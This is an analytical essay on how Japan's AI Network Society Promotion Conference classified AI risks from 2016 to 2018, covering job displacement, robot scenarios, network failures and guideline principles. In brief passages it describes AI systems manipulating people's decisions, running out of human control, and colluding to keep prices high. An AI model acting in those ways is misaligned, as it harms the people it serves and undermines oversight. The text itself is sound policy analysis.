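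Since the 1990s, information technology had replaced many people in mid-level routine jobs, but services and transport had taken on enough workers to prevent mass unemployment. Some researchers feared that AI would replace people in services and transport too, leaving displaced workers with no other sector to move to. The Conference cited Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) on this point. Inequality might also rise at first if AI advanced too quickly, because firms have to reorganise before a new technology brings growth and new jobs.

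The Conference gave five reasons for caution about these forecasts:

- The lists of threatened occupations rested on subjective predictions.
- Whether employers replace people depends on the price of the technology, which the forecasts ignored.
- The forecasts also ignored the jobs that economic growth might create.
- The effects depend on how far ahead one looks.
- AI could affect work in good ways too, for example by reducing stress and helping women, older people and disabled people to work.

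These are good reasons to doubt the size and timing of the predicted job losses, but they don't show that the losses would be small. A technology's price protects jobs only while it stays high. The Conference acknowledged in a footnote that economies might grow without creating jobs, which weakens the third reason.

Japan looked especially exposed because so much of its work was still routine. The Conference cited a 2016 comparison by De La Rica and Gortazar in which Japan ranked fourth of 22 countries on this measure, behind South Korea, Italy and Russia. Japanese firms had traditionally kept their permanent staff for a long time and trained them in company-specific skills, which made replacing them expensive and had slowed the effects of earlier technology. Some experts thought AI would eventually end these employment practices. Part-time, temporary and other non-permanent workers had less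 protection and mostly did routine work.

But Japan's workforce was shrinking, and some industries could not find enough people. In those industries, AI might fill vacancies instead of replacing workers.

Another member of the Committee, Shinya Ouchi, argued that the old system had worked because technology changed slowly enough for firms to retrain people and move them to other posts. Ouchi thought technology now changed too fast for this, and that many office jobs were already in danger. This argument casts doubt on some of the Committee's scenarios, which depend on such moves. In them, counter staff in local government become policy planners, and information-desk staff go on to more valuable work. The Committee did not estimate how many of these staff could do the new jobs, or how many policy planners a town needs.

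The Conference concluded that schools and employers had to change how they taught and trained people, and that this work should start at once because results would take years.

### The fields left over

In July 2018, six of the twelve fields still had no assessment: crisis management, education and learning, work, property, hobbies and entertainment, and money. The preliminary assessment had covered parts of at least four of them. Its disaster-response use case dealt with crisis management, its lending use case with money, and its education use case with both education and work, since it included career planning and job-hunting.

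The Conference planned to assess the six missing fields after the 2018 report. By June 2020 its secretariat was working on a new version of the ecosystem outlook, partly to help a separate study group on the economics of AI. The Conference's paper on this version looks ahead to about 2025 and 2035, and its cases include finance and crisis management. Its category for how people work and spend their free time covers two more of the missing fields. Education and property do not appear in its overview. Because the secretariat had by then organised the subject around individuals and firms, the paper does not complete the assessment of the twelve fields.

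## What kinds of risk were identified, and how were they used?

The Conference and the study group before it classified the risks of AI differently each year from 2016 to 2018. In 2016 the study group used ten kinds of risk. In 2017 the Conference treated three of these as common to every use of AI. In 2018 it sorted the problems from its case studies into nine types and matched these to principles for users. The later lists were easier to turn into guidance, but several of the earlier risks dropped out, including crime, threats to democracy and loss of control.

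### The robot scenarios of 2016

The study group divided risks into functional risks, in which an AI network fails to do properly what people expect of it, and risks to law and rights, in which it harms legally protected interests. In the draft of its 2016 report, the group explained that it had chosen robots for its trial because they are physical objects, so it is fairly easy to imagine where people will use them and what could go wrong.

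The study group wrote 20 scenarios, two for each kind of risk, and estimated when each would arise, how likely it was and how much harm it would do. The table below gives its ratings in that order. The number is one of the four stages of AI networking.

| Kind of risk | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| *Functional:* security | Hackers take over a robot and steal information (1, high, medium) | Hackers attack the cloud service behind the robots (2, high, large) |
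| Communications | A network delay or failure stops a robot (1, high, medium) | An unforeseen connection makes a robot behave unexpectedly (2, low, large) |
| Opacity | A poor interface hides why a robot acted (1, high, small) | Several linked AI systems steer a robot and nobody can trace why it acted (2, medium, large) |
| Loss of control | Someone hijacks a robot's built-in software (1, low, large) | A partly automated car fails and its out-of-practice driver can't take over (1, medium, medium) |
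| *Law and rights:* accidents | The driver of a partly automated car lets go of the wheel (1, medium, medium) | Cars share false information and paralyse traffic (2, low, large) |
| Crime | Fraudsters use a friendly-looking robot to collect money (1, medium, medium) | Someone hijacks an AI linked to another person's brain and commits a crime through them (3, uncertain, medium) |
| Consumers | An owner doesn't update a robot dog, and burglars exploit it (1, high, medium) | The company behind a robot dog's songs goes bankrupt, and the silence harms its elderly owner's health (2, medium, medium) |
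| Privacy | A robot infers facts about someone's health, and false or stigmatising information spreads (1, uncertain, uncertain) | A drone delivers unwanted goods because of what someone said to a robot (2, medium, medium) |
| Dignity and autonomy | A robot manipulates someone's decisions by controlling their information (2, medium, large) | A robot recreates a dead person (3, low, uncertain) |
| Democracy and government | Foreigners, including terrorists, avoid border checks by "landing" through remote-controlled robots (1, low, uncertain) | Abandoned robots band together and demand the vote (4, low, large) |

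The study group gave only the attack on the cloud service high ratings for both likelihood and harm. The group expected large harm in only one of the ten first-stage scenarios, but in five of the seven second-stage scenarios. This fits its view that networks magnify harm, but the ratings are the members' opinions, and the tables include no reasons for them.

The two families overlap because a functional failure often causes the harm to someone's rights. For example, a driver who can't take control of a car appears under loss of control and one who lets go of the wheel appears under accidents, though both could easily be the same person in the same crash. The study group partly dealt with this by listing further risks that each scenario could lead to. A hacked robot, for instance, could lead to leaked personal data and crime.

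The exercise changed the study group's mind about when systems might run out of control. In its interim report of April 2016, the group had expected this only in the fourth stage, when systems would be highly autonomous. After considering the scenarios about hijacked software and the out-of-practice driver, it decided that people could also lose control on a small scale in the first stage. Because such failures could spread between robots, it concluded that someone would have to deal with the whole chain of failures.

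The table also included possible responses. If someone hijacked a robot, its operators could disconnect it from the network, stop it and then restore it. The study group suggested preparing for manual operation in case a traffic system failed. It also proposed a register of robots to help prevent fraud. These responses are more specific than most later guidance.

### The three common risks

The Conference again left the three common risks out of its individual tables in 2018, and described them as follows:

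- **Security:** hackers, for example, stop an AI system from working properly.
- **Opacity:** many AI systems are linked in complicated ways, and because people can't see how some of them work, they can't see how the whole network works either.
- **Loss of control:** an attack or fault makes an AI system difficult or impossible to control, and all the systems connected to it stop working properly.

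It added in a footnote that these risks were especially important to address because they applied to every use case. All three come from the four functional risks of 2016. The fourth, communications failure, stayed in the tables.

The Committee didn't apply the rule consistently. Its town-planning tables include hackers, traffic signals that nobody can control and a city that can't explain its AI system's decision. When another table omits opacity, readers therefore can't tell whether the Committee thought it unimportant there or was following the rule. The general definition also has limited practical use, because someone refused a bank loan without explanation needs a different remedy from the victim of an unexplained car crash.

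### Eleven points to watch

The Conference also drew eleven points from the 2017 assessment for its later work, and the summary in its draft report mentions five of them. One is about the mix of different AI systems on one network, and another is about the mix of people who use AI and people who don't or can't. In 2018 the Conference explained the problem with mixed systems in more detail, saying that old and new systems might have to work together and that systems with competing goals might have to negotiate.

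Two of the issues concern responsibility. One is how to divide work between people and AI, and the other is who should be liable after an accident. Another issue is how to let data flow while protecting privacy. The full list also covers how intellectual property law should treat AI-generated works and training data, and it includes competition because of the danger of price coordination.

Most of these are unsettled policy questions, while the robot scenarios describe particular accidents and crimes. Liability rules, for example, decide who pays for a harm, but liability isn't itself a kind of harm. A government probably needs this sort of list more than another scenario about a hacked robot. But the list leaves the questions open, and a developer couldn't do much with it.

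### Nine types of problem

In 2018 the Conference needed categories to help it write principles for users. It labelled each problem from its five case studies, one of which was fully automated driving, with one or more of nine types. For instance, a crash that nobody can explain was labelled "safety" and "black box". The last column of the table gives the Draft AI Utilization Principles that the Conference matched to each type.

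| Group | Type of problem | Examples | Matching principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting life, safety, rights and interests | Safety | Preventing accidents | Proper use; safety |
| | Legitimacy and fairness of AI's judgements | Discrimination, bioethics | Proper learning; dignity and autonomy; fairness |
| | Privacy | Respect for privacy, profiling | Privacy |
| Relations between people and AI | Division of roles | Human judgement, cooperation between those involved | Proper use |
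| | Acceptance | Explaining AI to users | Accountability |
| Mainly technical | Black box | Finding the cause of an accident | Transparency |
| | Security | Protection from hackers | Security |
| | Coordination between AI systems | Negotiation and adjustment | Collaboration |
| Data | Data that AI learns from | Accuracy | Proper learning |

The Conference noted that most of these problems would need both social and technical solutions, so the "technical" label only indicates where technology matters most. It also said education, help for accident victims and changes to the law, none of which has its own type, needed further study.

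### Six problems that come from networking

The Conference also looked separately at what might go wrong because AI systems were connected. It expected many companies' systems to link up in complicated ways and share information. Some "foundational" AI systems would coordinate the others, and so would gather a great deal of information and authority. The Conference identified six problems:

1. Trouble at one operator spreads through the whole system.
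2. AI systems fail to coordinate or reach agreement.
3. The systems interact in such complicated ways that nobody can check how they made a decision.
4. A few AI systems become too influential, and their decisions put firms or individuals at a disadvantage.
5. Different sectors share personal information and a foundational AI system collects it, which violates people's privacy.
6. An AI system does something nobody expected.

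Ordinary computer networks have some of these problems too. The Conference treated AI separately because AI systems can change their own outputs by learning and may act autonomously, which could create new risks or make old ones worse. It was thinking mainly of the second stage of AI networking.

The list mixes causes with consequences. Unexpected behaviour, for example, could easily cause a failure of coordination, and the category is vague enough to cover almost anything. The fourth problem is more distinctive because it doesn't require a malfunction. If most employers relied on the same system to judge job applicants, someone it rated badly might find it hard to get a job anywhere.

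The Conference described in the most detail how trouble in one operator's AI system could spread to other AI systems that depend on it. The trouble might start with a hacking attack, a technical fault, a disaster that cuts communications, a wrong prediction or false data. If it spreads, the network might stop working, or keep working but no longer bring the benefits people expected.

One of the Conference's examples is a supply chain in which the companies' AI systems plan production together. If one company's system predicts the wrong production volume or circulates false data, the other companies base their plans on the error, and the chain ends up with too much stock, too little stock or a shortage of raw materials. This can happen even if no machine breaks down and every other system works correctly.

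In another example, AI systems share out ambulances and hospital places after a disaster. One hospital loses its connection and its AI system stops working. The other systems then lack the information to allocate resources properly, and patients may not get the right emergency treatment. The Conference labelled this a problem of coordination and safety, and the supply-chain example a problem of coordination and data.

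The two failures would need different precautions. Companies in a supply chain could check each other's figures before acting on them, while ambulance crews would need a way to work without data from the disconnected hospital. The Conference didn't say how far either failure would spread, or when someone should disconnect a system. It did call for research into AI that could monitor other AI systems, stop them or disconnect them from the network, but such AI wouldn't help a hospital that had already lost its connection.

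### From risks to principles

The Committee made its preliminary assessment to inform the Draft AI R&D Guidelines, but many of the principles in them were older than the assessment. The study group had published eight draft principles in its April 2016 interim report, covering transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Several correspond closely to the study group's risk categories, which appeared in the same report. Transparency corresponds to opacity, for example, and controllability to loss of control. The study group wrote the robot scenarios later, so they can't have been the source of the principles, though they could illustrate them.

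The study group gave more detail in its draft report of June 2016. On controllability, it wanted developers to assess what might happen if many different AI systems shared a network, if users modified a system, or if an AI modified itself. Possible precautions included limits on a system's abilities and network access, and a way to stop it in an emergency.

By 2017 there were nine principles. The Conference listed the new one, on collaboration, first. Under this principle, developers should pay attention to whether their AI systems can connect and work with others. According to the Conference's later summary, the accompanying explanation encouraged developers to share information, follow international standards and license essential patents on fair terms.

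This new principle fits the preliminary assessment well, since the Committee concentrated on what people would gain when AI systems cooperated. But the study group had already listed the same goal as a future task in 2016, so the assessment may only have strengthened the case for it. The link is clearer for the three common risks, because security, opacity and loss of control each had a corresponding principle for developers (security, transparency and controllability).

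In 2018 the Conference said that it had prepared the ten Draft AI Utilization Principles with the nine types of problem in mind, and it matched the problems to the principles in a footnote. This was the most direct use of the assessment. But matching a problem to a principle doesn't solve it, and many of the principles require very little. Under the collaboration principle, for example, users should be aware that networking can create or increase risks. The Conference repeated all six network problems beneath this principle as examples, but didn't tell users what to do about them.

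The same principle encourages service providers and business users to adopt common data formats so that AI systems can connect more easily. This could bring benefits, but it could also give faults more ways to spread. The Conference said that organisations should be free to decide whether to join or leave a network, but that freedom might be of little use to a small supplier whose main customer required it to connect.

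The Conference was more specific about when a person should review an AI system's judgement. It suggested considering:

- the rights and wishes of the people affected;
- how reliable the AI was compared with a person;
- how much time there was to decide;
- what ability one could expect of the user.

In the ambulance example, a dispatcher may have only seconds to decide, so requiring a careful review of every recommendation would make little sense. A bank deciding on a loan usually has more time. The Conference left the question of when to require human review for further discussion and set no threshold.

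### What dropped out

The nine types don't include loss of control, even though the Conference still called it one of the three common risks in the same report. The ten principles for users don't include controllability either. The Conference mentioned loss of control only as an example under collaboration, and touched on it under proper use when it asked what should happen when an AI hands over to a person. One possible reason is that users can't redesign a system, though they can practise taking over from it, as the study group recommended for drivers in 2016.

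Crime is also missing from the types of risk. The Conference listed criminal misuse, such as impersonation, as a task for future work on security. Leaving it out makes some sense, because a fraudster won't follow voluntary principles. But honest users and service providers can still make fraud harder, as the register of robots was supposed to do.

The democracy category was probably easy to drop because its scenarios, such as stray robots demanding the vote, were too odd to worry most governments in 2018. The study group had a more realistic scenario under dignity and autonomy, in which a robot manipulates people's decisions by controlling what information they receive. The group thought this could in turn threaten democracy, and rated the harm as large.

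Manipulation doesn't fit any of the nine types well. The Conference matched the dignity and autonomy principle to the type "legitimacy and fairness", but its examples of that type were discrimination and bioethics. It did raise manipulation as a topic for discussion, asking whether to expect users to watch out for it and who else should take responsibility. Users seem poorly placed to watch out for it, since people often don't know they are being manipulated.

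### Later guidelines

The Conference completed its principles for users in the *AI Utilization Guidelines* of August 2019, which kept the ten headings from 2018 and added explanations of how to apply them. In April 2024 the communications ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry replaced these guidelines and the 2017 draft for developers with the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which they have since revised.

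Safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability remain separate principles in the 2024 guidelines. Dignity and autonomy are now part of a broader "human-centric" principle, which also covers manipulation and disinformation and so brings back part of the concern about democracy. Fair competition also has its own principle. Collaboration is no longer a separate principle, and the ministries put the ability of AI systems to connect and work together under innovation. The guidelines therefore keep more of the old principle's support for connection than of its warning about it.

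### A newer account of interacting AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) starts from the goals of the AI systems involved and distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, AI agents have compatible goals but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate in a way that people don't want, for example by keeping prices high. The paper also discusses seven factors that increase the risk, including network effects and feedback between systems that adapt to each other.

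The Conference anticipated some of this. The spreading faults it described are a kind of network effect, and its failures of coordination could include both miscoordination and conflict. However, it treated the two as a single problem, although they need different solutions. A common data format might help two self-driving cars with the shared goal of merging safely, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between two hospitals' AI systems that are each requesting the last ambulance for their own patients.

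The main omission from the six network problems is collusion. The Conference had warned about price coordination in 2017, but in 2018 it considered only the risk that AI systems would fail to cooperate. Its list does include the loss of privacy and the power of a few dominant systems, which are easy to miss if one looks only at the goals of the AI systems and not at the people whose data they use.
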